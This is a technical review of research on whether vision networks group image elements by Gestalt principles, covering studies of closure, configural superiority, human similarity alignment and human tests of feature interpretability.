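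In the last step, several pretrained vision transformers serve as students. For each triplet, training compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q and reduces

Σ p log(p / q)

where the sum covers the three pairs. If the teacher gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the leopard example and a student that relies on texture gives 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, the penalty is 0.42. It is zero if the probabilities are the same. In practice, the method first divides the student's similarities by 100. A second penalty discourages the student's weights from moving far from their original values, to preserve what it has already learned.

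The team tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The largest gains came when the three pictures belonged to broadly different categories. On these triplets, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36.1% to 57.4% of the time, and the aligned networks 65.7% to 68.6%. An individual agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. The networks could exceed this because they had learned what people typically choose, and individuals sometimes choose differently.

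When all three pictures came from the same category, such as three dogs, the gains were generally smaller. The aligned networks scored between 58.9% and 62.9%, and DINOv1 already scored 62.9% before alignment. The aligned networks were also more uncertain about the triplets on which people took longer to respond. For broadly different categories, the correlation between uncertainty and response time was at most 0.18 before alignment and about 0.5 afterwards.

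Alignment also made the networks more useful for other tasks. With only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy rose for every network on the BREEDS tests, where the test images show different subtypes from the training images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks often misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains suggest that human similarity judgements contain information that ordinary training misses, but they don't show what a network uses to recognise a particular image.

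### Organisation by meaning instead of grouping

AligNet suggests an alternative to building networks that group as people do. A network's features may become intelligible because it organises images by meaning, even if it never divides them into visual groups. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that an ordinary vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After alignment, it placed them close to other animals. We could then explain that the network treats a lizard like a dog because both are animals, which people readily understand.

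This partly answers the critics' question of how a network treats two things as similar. AligNet directly reduces the bias towards appearance that Mahner and colleagues found in networks, whereas better grouping might not. Some evidence also suggests that networks with broad semantic alignment tend to have more interpretable features.

In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, Klaus-Robert Müller, one of AligNet's authors, calls the research "an important step toward more interpretable, cognitively grounded AI". The article also says that the research makes AI less of a "black box". But the similarities that place a leopard among the animals would be the same whether the network had used the head, the fur or the branch, so they don't show which of these it used.

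Defenders of grouping can add that AligNet compares one vector per picture, and that this vector may still not show which object has which property. Greff and colleagues described this problem, and Klaus Greff worked on both papers. The two approaches are compatible, since researchers could in principle train the vectors of separate slots to match human similarity judgements.

Matching people's similarity judgments also doesn't ensure that individual units have a clear meaning. Suppose two units represent an animal as (1, 0) and a piece of furniture as (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The similarity between them is unchanged, but the second unit now responds equally to animals and furniture. A sparse autoencoder might recover the two original directions, but AligNet itself doesn't favor them over the rotated ones, which are harder for people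 to interpret.

Neither harmonisation nor AligNet trains networks to follow Gestalt principles. Harmonisation uses maps of important regions, which do not show which regions belong together, and AligNet uses odd-one-out choices, which compare whole pictures. A network could agree with people on both tasks and still not group Wertheimer's dots into pairs. The AlexNet fine-tuned on contours learned good continuation without any training on what people consider important or similar.

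The experiments on contours, hidden parts, important regions and similarity also did not measure interpretability. Fel and colleagues say that more human-like models would solve problems of interpretability, and Muttenthaler and colleagues describe their work as a path towards interpretable systems, but both groups tested whether networks and people gave similar responses. They did not test whether people could describe the networks' features or use an explanation to predict the networks' decisions.

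## Whether networks group as people do

If ordinary training already made networks group as people do, there would be little reason to design or train them for it. If a network designed or trained for grouping still grouped by a different process than people do, its explanations could mislead people about new images. Researchers have tested networks for Gestalt effects since at least 2018. They have often disagreed, partly because they measured different things.

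### The first tests of closure

In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks through Gestalt Theory*, Amanatiadis, Kaburlasos and Kosmatopoulos (2018) tested six Gestalt principles by altering images and measuring how much worse a network performed. To test closure, they hid parts of handwritten digits. AlexNet, trained on such digits, still recognised them until about 30% of a digit was missing. To test proximity, they redrew the digits as dots, and the network still recognised them when the dots were less than 5 mm apart. They tested the other principles on Inception V1, trained on ImageNet. To test continuation, they warped half of a picture. This made little difference, so they suggested that the principle might not apply to these networks. They concluded that convolutional networks follow most Gestalt principles.

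Such tests are weak evidence of grouping. A 7 with a quarter of its strokes missing may still look more like a 7 than like any other digit, so a network can label it correctly without filling in the missing parts. The similarity test changed the colour of a whole object, which shows whether the label depends on colour but not whether the network groups elements of the same colour. The study also didn't compare the networks with people on the same images.

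In the same year, Baker and colleagues published "Deep convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours." They trained a new output unit for AlexNet to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, using rectangles with complete outlines. The network could then also classify rectangles only suggested by fragments, as in a Kanizsa figure. To find which pixels affected its answers, the team added random noise to the images and averaged the noise that had changed the answer. When people do this task, their answers are also affected by pixels along the illusory edges, where nothing is drawn. Baker and colleagues found no sign of this in the network.

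Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, objected that the noise method examines only the image, while a completed contour may exist only in a network's internal activity. They compared the activity that three kinds of picture produced: a complete triangle c, its three corners in the right positions a, and the same corners turned the wrong way d. Their closure measure is

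C = s(a, c) − s(d, c)

where s is the cosine similarity of two activation vectors. If the aligned corners have a similarity of 0.9 to the complete triangle and the disordered corners 0.7, closure is 0.2. The corners left out between 50% and 95% of each side. The team always rotated the complete triangle relative to the corners, so overlapping pixels couldn't explain the result.

In an Inception network trained on ImageNet, closure grew as the visible corners became longer. The same architecture showed no closure after training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. It showed a little closure before any training and after training on photographs with random labels. A small convolutional network trained on only three categories also showed closure, but a network without local connections did not, although it classified the photographs equally well. Kim and colleagues concluded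 that closure can arise from learning about natural images and doesn't have to be innate.

The two results are compatible, because a late layer may respond to three corners much as it responds to a triangle even if nothing in the network represents an edge across the gap. Baker and colleagues tested for the edge, and Kim and colleagues expected their network to fail that test. A separate weakness of Kim and colleagues' measure is that a network detecting three corners pointing outwards would score above zero without filling in anything, because aligned corners are part of a complete triangle and disordered corners are not.

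### Configural superiority in sixteen networks

Configural superiority, an effect measured in people, provides a test of whether networks group as people do. In one example, three squares each contain a diagonal line leaning to the left, and a fourth contains one leaning to the right. When the same L-shaped corner is added to every square, the diagonal and corner form a triangle in three of them and an arrow in the fourth. People then find the odd square much faster. The added corner is the same everywhere and gives no clue by itself, so the relation between the corner and the diagonal must be what helps them.

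Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 networks for this effect. Eight were convolutional networks trained with labels, including three with designs based on the primate brain. Four were vision transformers trained with labels, and four learned without labels. All were trained on ImageNet except PredNet, which learned to predict the next frame of driving videos.

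Networks like these have no reaction times, so the researchers measured how far apart two images were in a layer's activity. If D_base is the distance between the two original images and D_comp the distance after adding the same context to both, the configural effect is

CE = (D_comp − D_base) / (D_comp + D_base)

If the distance grows from 2 to 3, the effect is 1/5, or 0.2. This counts as superiority, because the context made the images easier to tell apart. If the distance shrinks from 2 to 1, the effect is −0.33, which counts as inferiority.

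The first experiment started with two images, each containing one dot in a different place. Adding a second dot at the same place in both images could put the two dots close together in one image and far apart in the other, or make the pairs slope differently. Adding a third dot could form a straight line in only one image. People find the odd image faster with the added dots, by 0.38 seconds for proximity, 0.36 for straight lines and 0.22 for slope.

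At the output layer, most of the convolutional networks trained with labels showed superiority for proximity and straight lines, and half showed it for slope. The effects ranked in the same order by size as they do in people. The transformers responded reliably only to proximity, and three of the four networks trained without labels showed inferiority throughout.

The results were very different before the output layer. The added dots had almost no effect in early layers, and in the middle layers they made the images harder to tell apart. The networks could detect dots, since all of them responded strongly from the middle layers on when a single dot was added to a blank noisy background.

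The second experiment used line drawings from a 1977 study of people and concentrated on the five sets for which context had helped people most. The networks trained with labels showed superiority for three of these sets, but only three of the 16 networks showed it for all five. Nearly every network also showed superiority for at least one of the five sets in which context had slowed people down most. Across all 17 sets, no network's effects correlated significantly with people's. Replacing the triangles with unfamiliar shapes hardly changed the results, so the networks weren't simply responding to familiar shapes from their training.

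Biscione and Bowers consider the main difference between networks and people to be where the effect occurs. In the human brain, configural superiority appears in areas that respond to shape, which come before the areas that identify objects. This fits the usual view that people group parts to recognise things. A network that shows grouping only in the layer that produces the label can't have used that grouping to produce it. This would be a serious problem for an explanation based on those groups, because they would be a result of the decision rather than a reason for it.

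The evidence for this conclusion has gaps. In most of these convolutional networks, the output layer is the only one in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. AlexNet has several such layers and showed superiority in the earlier ones too, so the type of layer may matter more than its position. The distance also counts all units equally, so if a few units in a middle layer responded to the arrangement and thousands responded to the separate dots, the thousands would dominate the result. Using different images and a different measure, Kim and colleagues found closure in all of the last eleven layers of Inception that they examined.

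The result also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a layer has two units, and the original images produce the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the context added, they produce (3, 0) and (1.5, 2.6). The Euclidean distance grows from 1.41 to 3, which gives a configural effect of 0.36. But the angle between the vectors shrinks from 90 to 60 degrees, so by cosine similarity the images become more alike. When Biscione and Bowers repeated their analysis with cosine similarity, the effects were much weaker, and some cases of superiority turned into inferiority. They prefer Euclidean distance because networks use the size of their activations in later computations.

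### Testing closure again

Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the dispute in *Finding Closure* by applying both measures to the same nine convolutional networks. They used Kanizsa figures and line fragments that resemble a shape with parts of its outline hidden. The table gives the number of networks that showed closure.

| Measure | Line fragments | Kanizsa figures |
|---|---|---|
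| Similarity to a complete triangle | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Configural effect | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

There was less agreement than the totals suggest. Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 showed closure in all four tests. ResNet-50 showed it in both tests of the configural effect and neither test of similarity, while SqueezeNet did the opposite. Six networks showed closure for Kanizsa triangles, all weakly. The configural effect disappeared or turned negative when roughly half or more of each side was missing.

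Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be better at completing hidden outlines than illusory ones. They also point out that networks trained to classify learn to use everything in a picture, including the black discs, which have nothing to do with the illusory shape. A more basic problem is that the two measures disagree. If a network's closure depends on how one calculates it, saying that the network "has closure" is too vague to support an explanation. The statement would have to name the figures, the layer and the measure.

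### A wider criticism

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that the usual comparisons between networks and people don't test which features produce the networks' good predictions. Researchers call deep networks the best models of human vision because they classify photographs accurately, predict many of people's errors and predict brain activity better than other models do. But a network could use texture to predict answers that people base on shape, for example, if the two usually occur together in the test images. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run experiments that vary one factor at a time, as psychologists do, and claim that networks account for almost no results of such experiments.

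Defenders can reply that failing a psychological test may show only that a network lacks some component or kind of training. Kim and colleagues don't present their network as a model of human cognition, and they suggest that feedback connections or a different input might be enough for it to pass Baker's test. Doshi and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment the critics ask for. They varied only the alignment of the elements in a contour, and their network passed after suitable training.

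People can understand a network's groups even if the network isn't a good model of the human visual system. For the groups to help explain its decisions, they only need to match the groups people form on the images it will classify. This lowers the standard but doesn't remove the objection. A network may match people on ordinary photographs only because several cues agree there, and experiments that separate the cues are still the best way to find out.

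### Grouping inside pretrained transformers

The early studies mostly tested networks trained to classify. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, examined transformers trained as masked autoencoders. They reduced the activity of certain attention heads to its three main directions of variation and displayed these as colours. The triangle in a Kanizsa figure appeared in a different colour from its surroundings when the discs were aligned, but not when they were turned out of alignment. Along a dotted curve, the blank gaps had much the same colour as the dots.

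These pictures show that the network's activity can depend on the arrangement of distant elements. But the researchers chose which heads to display, and they don't report how many heads respond this way or how often. They also acknowledge that their findings are correlational, so the network may not use this activity for anything.

The team checked one of the results more systematically on 1,495 photographs in which people had outlined the objects. The single direction of greatest variation in activity largely separated object pixels from background pixels in both a transformer and a convolutional network, each trained to fill in missing parts of images.

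Separating figure from ground is only part of what Greff and colleagues call binding, which also requires representing which parts belong to the same object. If a photograph shows two dogs side by side on a lawn, a direction for "figure" gives both dogs the same value. A network could therefore separate the dogs from the lawn without representing that there are two of them.

*Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* comes closer to testing whether parts belong together. It measures how much of the variation in a transformer's main features can be explained by outlines that people drew. On COCO photographs, the figure was 63.7% for a transformer trained on ImageNet and 55.9% for the best one trained only on computer-generated patterns. It was 36.7% for a network with random weights and 19.4% for the raw colours. Much of the ability to separate objects therefore doesn't depend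 on training with images of real objects. But in a photograph of a bicycle, the networks trained on photographs gave the centre of a wheel and its spokes similar features, while those trained on generated patterns did not. A network apparently has to be trained on images that show parts together before it can join parts that look different. Psychologists before Wertheimer similarly explained grouping by past experience of seeing parts together.

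The same measure gave mixed results on drawings of Gestalt effects. The table shows the percentage of the variation that people's groups accounted for. The generated patterns are from the Shaders KML version.

| Effect | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on generated patterns | Random weights | Raw colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 53.1 | 34.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Kanizsa figures | 21.7 | 14.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
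| Connectedness | 6.0 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 13.4 |
| Continuity | 6.3 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 28.5 |
| Enclosure | 15.8 | 64.8 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Proximity | 24.4 | 52.0 | 4.3 | 28.9 |
| Similarity | 4.9 | 21.5 | 21.9 | 73.4 |

The paper's conclusion that only closure is present is too simple for the network trained on generated patterns, which scored higher on connectedness, enclosure and proximity than on closure. For similarity, the colours of the image alone matched people's groups quite well, but after training on ImageNet the main features held hardly any of this colour information. The information may survive in weaker features, which this measure ignores.

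Li and colleagues also found that training to classify can weaken a network's sensitivity to the arrangement of a picture. Their test shows an original photograph and two versions that keep its local textures but scramble their arrangement, and the task is to pick the odd one out. The 32 people tested saw each set of images for 0.8 seconds. Most networks trained to classify did worse than people, while some that had learned to fill in missing parts or to match images with text did better. When the team then trained these networks to classify ImageNet photographs, their scores on the odd-one-out test fell.

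In transformers trained to classify, this sensitivity was almost perfect in some early layers and declined towards the output. Biscione and Bowers found the opposite pattern, with Gestalt effects appearing only at the end of the network. The two tests measure different things, and Li and colleagues say that theirs doesn't directly test Gestalt principles. A network might also pick out the original photograph because the two scrambled versions share traces of the method that produced them. Li and colleagues' result is still relevant to explanations, because the networks people want to explain are usually ones that classify. A pretrained network may contain useful groups that it no longer relies on once it has been trained to classify.

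### Mistakes on the same images

Researchers can also compare a network's answers with people's without looking inside the network. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, did this for 45 models, using human data from earlier studies. Fifteen were image encoders, which turn a picture into a vector. Seven were vision-language models with public weights, and 23 were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

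The models had four tasks. In the first, they classified each of 80 black silhouettes as one of 16 kinds of object, such as a bear, a bicycle or a knife. In the second, they picked the odd colour out of three, and in the third, the odd object out of three. In the fourth, they counted the differently coloured sets of points in a scatterplot.

The silhouettes allow a comparison of mistakes, because the original study had recorded every answer of ten people. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Error consistency corrects for this:

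κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a person and a model each recognise 80 of 100 silhouettes. By chance they would both be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, which gives an expected agreement of 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 images, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 12 images instead of the expected four. A κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

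The ten people recognised 71.9% of the silhouettes on average. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489, ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the whole group, using the share of people who had recognised each image. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these reached a κ of 0.489. The table includes those four and some others for comparison.

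| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 0.329 |
| Masked autoencoder | 38.8 | 0.188 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than its predecessor, but its mistakes were much less like people's. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has trouble with the same images as people. With only 80 images, small differences in κ mean little, and Athreya and Malladi treat even the highest score as matching, not exceeding, the agreement between people.

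The masked autoencoder's low score should be interpreted with particular care, because such networks did well in the tests by Li and colleagues. A large difference in accuracy limits κ, although Athreya and Malladi say that the two can vary independently. The autoencoder recognised 38.8% of the silhouettes and people 71.9%, so they had to disagree on at least 33.1% of the answers. Since the expected agreement is about 0.45, κ couldn't have exceeded about 0.40, however human the autoencoder's mistakes were. Its accuracy was probably low partly because the test read its features in a very simple way, by choosing the category with the most similar average vector.

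### Whether silhouettes test closure

Athreya and Malladi count the silhouettes as a test of closure, reasoning that without texture or inner detail, a viewer has to rely on the overall shape. But a filled silhouette has an unbroken outline, so there is no gap to close. The task tests whether a model can recognise an object by its shape, which is important for networks that rely on texture, but not whether it can join separate fragments into a whole. A model might even recognise a silhouette from one part of its edge, such as the ears of a cat.

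A broader definition of closure could include people mentally restoring what the black area hides, such as a leg in front of the body, but the task doesn't show whether anyone needs to do this to give the right answer. A better test would break the outlines into fragments, scramble the fragments in half of the pictures, and compare how much the scrambling impairs people and models.

Two of the three tasks meant to test similarity, picking the odd colour and picking the odd object, compare separate items and don't involve grouping the elements of a scene. The third, counting the coloured sets in a scatterplot, comes closest to grouping, but no one had recorded people's answers to each plot. Athreya and Malladi could only compare the models with a published estimate that people can distinguish about 6 to 12 colours in a display. So none of the four tasks compares, image by image, how models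 and people group elements.

In the study, models that resembled people on one task did not necessarily resemble them on another. BEiT, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts, agreed least with people on the silhouettes but had the best score of all 45 models for counting colours. Model rankings on different tasks correlated only weakly to moderately (0.15 to 0.62). A claim that a model is "human-like" should therefore name the task.

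### Equal answers and equal processes

Even a κ of 1 would not show that a model and a person group in the same way. Some silhouettes are hard for any observer because they contain little information. For example, a bear seen from the front may be little more than a rounded block. A person who compares whole outlines and a model that relies on ears and paws would both fail on it, but for different reasons. If most of the difficult images are like this, κ will be high even if the two processes have little in common.

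Biscione and Bowers found activity in the middle layers that seems unlike human vision, but networks with such activity may still label most photographs as people do. The difference may then matter only for unusual images such as the leopard-print sofa, where the label depends on how the network forms groups and uses them.

Experiments that rearrange a picture's parts without changing them provide better evidence about the process than comparing answers does. In these experiments, networks with ordinary training show some human grouping, particularly by proximity and to some extent by closure, but they don't group as consistently as people do. Special architectures and training therefore still have something to add. But these experiments mostly show that a network's activity changes with the grouping. To find out whether the label depends on that activity, researchers have to intervene inside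 the network, for instance by swapping figure and ground in its activations.

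## Whether people understand such features better

The weakest part of the case for grouping is the claim that people understand grouped features better than ordinary ones. No published study appears to have tested this directly by comparing equally accurate networks with and without grouped features. The best evidence comes from experiments on networks not designed for grouping. These experiments show which features people find easy to understand and whether those features are related to groups.

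### Choosing between two images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people understand single units in nine vision networks. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant also saw two new images, one of each kind, and had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment covered 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

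With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately didn't score higher, and neither did networks whose decisions were more like people's.

People also understood less than the 80% suggests. When the team repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme new images, accuracy dropped sharply, although the examples stayed the same. People apparently learned what the strongest responses have in common but not how the unit responds to other images. Explaining a network's decision about an ordinary photograph often depends on these weaker responses.

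Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants can succeed at this task by elimination, which is a more basic flaw. If the nine weak examples all show corn and one of the new images does too, participants can choose the other image without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure the effect, the team replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

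Elimination helps more with some networks than with others, so the original scores, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, are hard to compare. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the order reverses. But this result depends on how the scores are corrected. ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 at most 46.4, so both achieved about 57% of the possible gain. The control experiment therefore shows that the original ranking is unreliable but doesn't establish a new one.

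### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that had no wrong image to eliminate. They tested six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, large pretrained networks that people reuse for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

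Single units often respond to several things, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network and tested the features in its dictionary. To find features that matter for decisions, they also trained a linear classifier on each network's output and selected the three features that contributed most to the label of each photograph. They used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for all six networks. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network, about 5,900 in total.

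For each feature, participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, plus a heatmap of where the feature responds in each photograph. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph.

To score a click, the team compared it with the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose values are no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

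s = 0.5 p / m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the mean lies at percentile 0.70. A click at percentile 0.85 is halfway between the mean and the maximum and scores 0.75. A click at percentile 0.35 is halfway between the minimum and the mean and scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, whether the feature responds in one small spot or across half the picture.

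Random clicks would average about 0.40 in this example, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level. About 70% of the clicks would fall below the mean and score 0.25 on average, while the other 30% would average 0.75. If the mean lay at percentile 0.90, random clicks would average 0.30. The chance level therefore varies somewhat between features. Random clicks score lower on features that respond in a small area, so this variation can't explain why such features did better.

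A greater concern is that people might score well by clicking on the main object without understanding the feature. The team's experiment with uninformative examples used the older task, not this one.

In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team computed two scores for the descriptions of about 300 features per network. The paper calls the first score plausibility, but description match is a better name because the score doesn't measure whether an explanation of a decision seems reasonable. CLIP turns the description and a small crop around the strongest response in each of the nine photographs into vectors. Description match is the average cosine similarity between the description and the crops. Descriptions paired with crops from other features average 0.19. The second score, agreement, uses a language model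 to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

Description match shows whether the words fit the crops, but words can fit the crops without naming what the feature responds to. If a feature responds to spots and all nine photographs show leopards, "leopard" may match the crops as well as "spots" does. The researchers acknowledge that the score is only a substitute for a direct test. They repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images and text, and ViT-B always did better than the four foundation models or tied with the best of them.

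The analysis includes 377 participants who passed the quality checks, and about 13,400 of their responses.

### The scores of the six networks

The table shows the median click score, description match and agreement, and the average confidence, for each network. The second column gives scores for the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, a different attribution method.

| Network | Click score | Click score with HSIC | Description match | Agreement | Confidence |
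|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, description match and agreement. The size of the gap is less certain, because with the HSIC heatmaps ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 0.064 to 0.014, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtake ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP have low click scores under both methods.

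The comparison may also favour the two networks that learned from labels, because the photographs came from ImageNet and the team chose features by their importance for ImageNet categories. Networks trained to name objects may have more features that suit this test.

The choice of dictionary seems to matter less. When Colin and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder from a different random start, about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close counterpart in the new dictionary, compared with 84% for DINOv2. But leaving out the features without a counterpart changed each network's click score by at most 0.033.

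People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. Someone who feels sure of a feature's meaning after seeing examples may therefore be wrong about where it will respond next. This is a problem for the many papers on grouping networks that support claims of interpretability only with pictures.

### What goes with a high score

The team then looked for network properties that correlate with high scores. The table gives some of these correlations across the six networks.

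| Property of the network | Click score | Description match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-binding accuracy | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Attention to the regions people use | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Fine similarity judgements (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Broad similarity judgements (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

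Object-binding accuracy, the property closest to grouping, measures how well one can tell from a network's representation whether two patches belong to the same object. It did not correlate significantly with any of the three scores. Neither did attention to the regions people use, which is the kind of agreement that Fel and colleagues trained their networks to increase. All three scores correlated significantly with locality and with broad similarity judgements, which compare pictures from different categories rather than the same category.

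Six networks are too few to rule out a relationship between better binding and features that people understand better, though the weak correlation at first seems to favour the critics. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.12 among six cases runs from −0.77 to 0.85. Even the correlation of 0.91 for locality has a wide interval, from 0.38 to 0.99.

There is also a mistake in how the paper labels these figures. It calls them Spearman correlations, which compare the networks' ranks. With six networks and no ties, the Spearman coefficient is

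ρ = 1 − Σ d² / 35

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. The sum of the squared differences is always even, so the possible values closest to 0.91 are 0.89 and 0.94. Neither 0.91, 0.99 nor 0.12 is possible. They are probably Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves. The paper also reports how its measures correlate with each other, and there the medians in the first table reproduce its figures of 0.82 (clicks and agreement) and 0.80 (description match and agreement) only with Pearson's formula. Spearman's would give 0.83 and 0.66. The difference has practical consequences, because a single network with unusual scores can change a Pearson correlation considerably.

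Object-binding accuracy also doesn't test Gestalt principles. A network can identify two patches as parts of the same dog because it has learned what dogs look like, without being sensitive to proximity or good continuation. And all six networks use ordinary square patches and have no slots, so the study provides little evidence about features that a network forms by grouping.

The researchers didn't experimentally change any of these properties either, for example by training the same network with and without a penalty for spread-out features. The closest comparison is between DINOv3 and DINOv2. DINOv3's training promotes local features, and its click score is 0.086 higher, but the two models also differ in other ways, including patch size. Colin and colleagues suggest training on people's odd-one-out judgements to make features easier to understand. AligNet is already trained this way,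 but they didn't test it.

### Local features and grouped features

Defenders of grouping might still take encouragement from the result for locality. A feature tied to one part of an object responds in a limited area, so grouping could produce the kind of feature that people understand. Whether it would depends on what the measure of locality captures. For a heatmap with n values x, it is

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √(Σx²)) / (√n − 1)

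A heatmap of four regions with the values (1, 0, 0, 0) has a locality of 1, and one with the values (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. The heatmaps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) both score 0.59, because the formula measures how few regions are active, not where they are or whether they belong together. A feature that responds to a single bright leaf would score higher than one that responds to both visible halves of a leopard behind a branch, although only the second corresponds to an object.

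Colin and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, the size of the heatmap as a compressed image file. A heatmap usually compresses to a smaller file when its active pixels are in one place than when they are scattered. Smaller files went with higher scores on all three measures, but only the correlation with agreement (−0.88) was significant. This is weak evidence that people understand a feature better when its active regions are connected.

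Locality and the click score also depend on heatmaps made with RISE, so errors in the heatmaps could affect both. These errors are less likely to affect agreement because the team computed it from the descriptions alone, although the people who wrote the descriptions had seen the heatmaps.

Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar effect among single units and found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's response is and how well people understood it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units, while Colin and colleagues correlated the averages of six networks. Networks whose features are more local on average may be easier to understand for some other reason, even if the most local features within each network are no easier than the rest. Colin and colleagues have click scores for thousands of features,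 so they could test whether more local features are easier to understand within each network.

### Recognising a scene from a small part

An explanation made of groups shows a person regions with visible boundaries. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, tested how much people can learn from regions chosen in different ways. They took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and covered everything except the most important 5% of each. They chose that 5% in four ways:

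- where earlier participants had looked while classifying the photograph
- where those participants had drawn an outline around the most relevant area
- where Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, gave the highest scores for a ResNet
- where XRAI gave the highest scores for the same ResNet.

XRAI is the most relevant of these to grouping, because it divides the photograph into coherent segments and then scores each one. In each trial, participants saw a label such as "desert", then the uncovered part of a photograph, and decided whether the two matched. In the first experiment, a wrong label could come from any other category, so people could again answer by elimination. For example, even someone who can't identify a dark square can tell that it doesn't come from a desert. In the second, the wrong label always came from the most similar category, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The 24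 people in the second experiment had the following error rates, in per cent.

| Scene | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 4.0 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Offices and dining rooms | 6.2 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 12.9 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 19.4 |

XRAI's segments worked well when one object defined the category. For rooms, they did worse than any other method because XRAI tended to highlight single areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair, a window or a dark computer screen. Grad-CAM more often included the dishes on a dining table, which help identify the room. A region with clear edges isn't necessarily informative, and for some scenes people need to see several things together. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation, because XRAI and Grad-CAM also compute importance differently.

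Participants' ratings of the segments followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 10, XRAI's segments averaged 8.6 for lighthouses and windmills but 4.5 for rooms.

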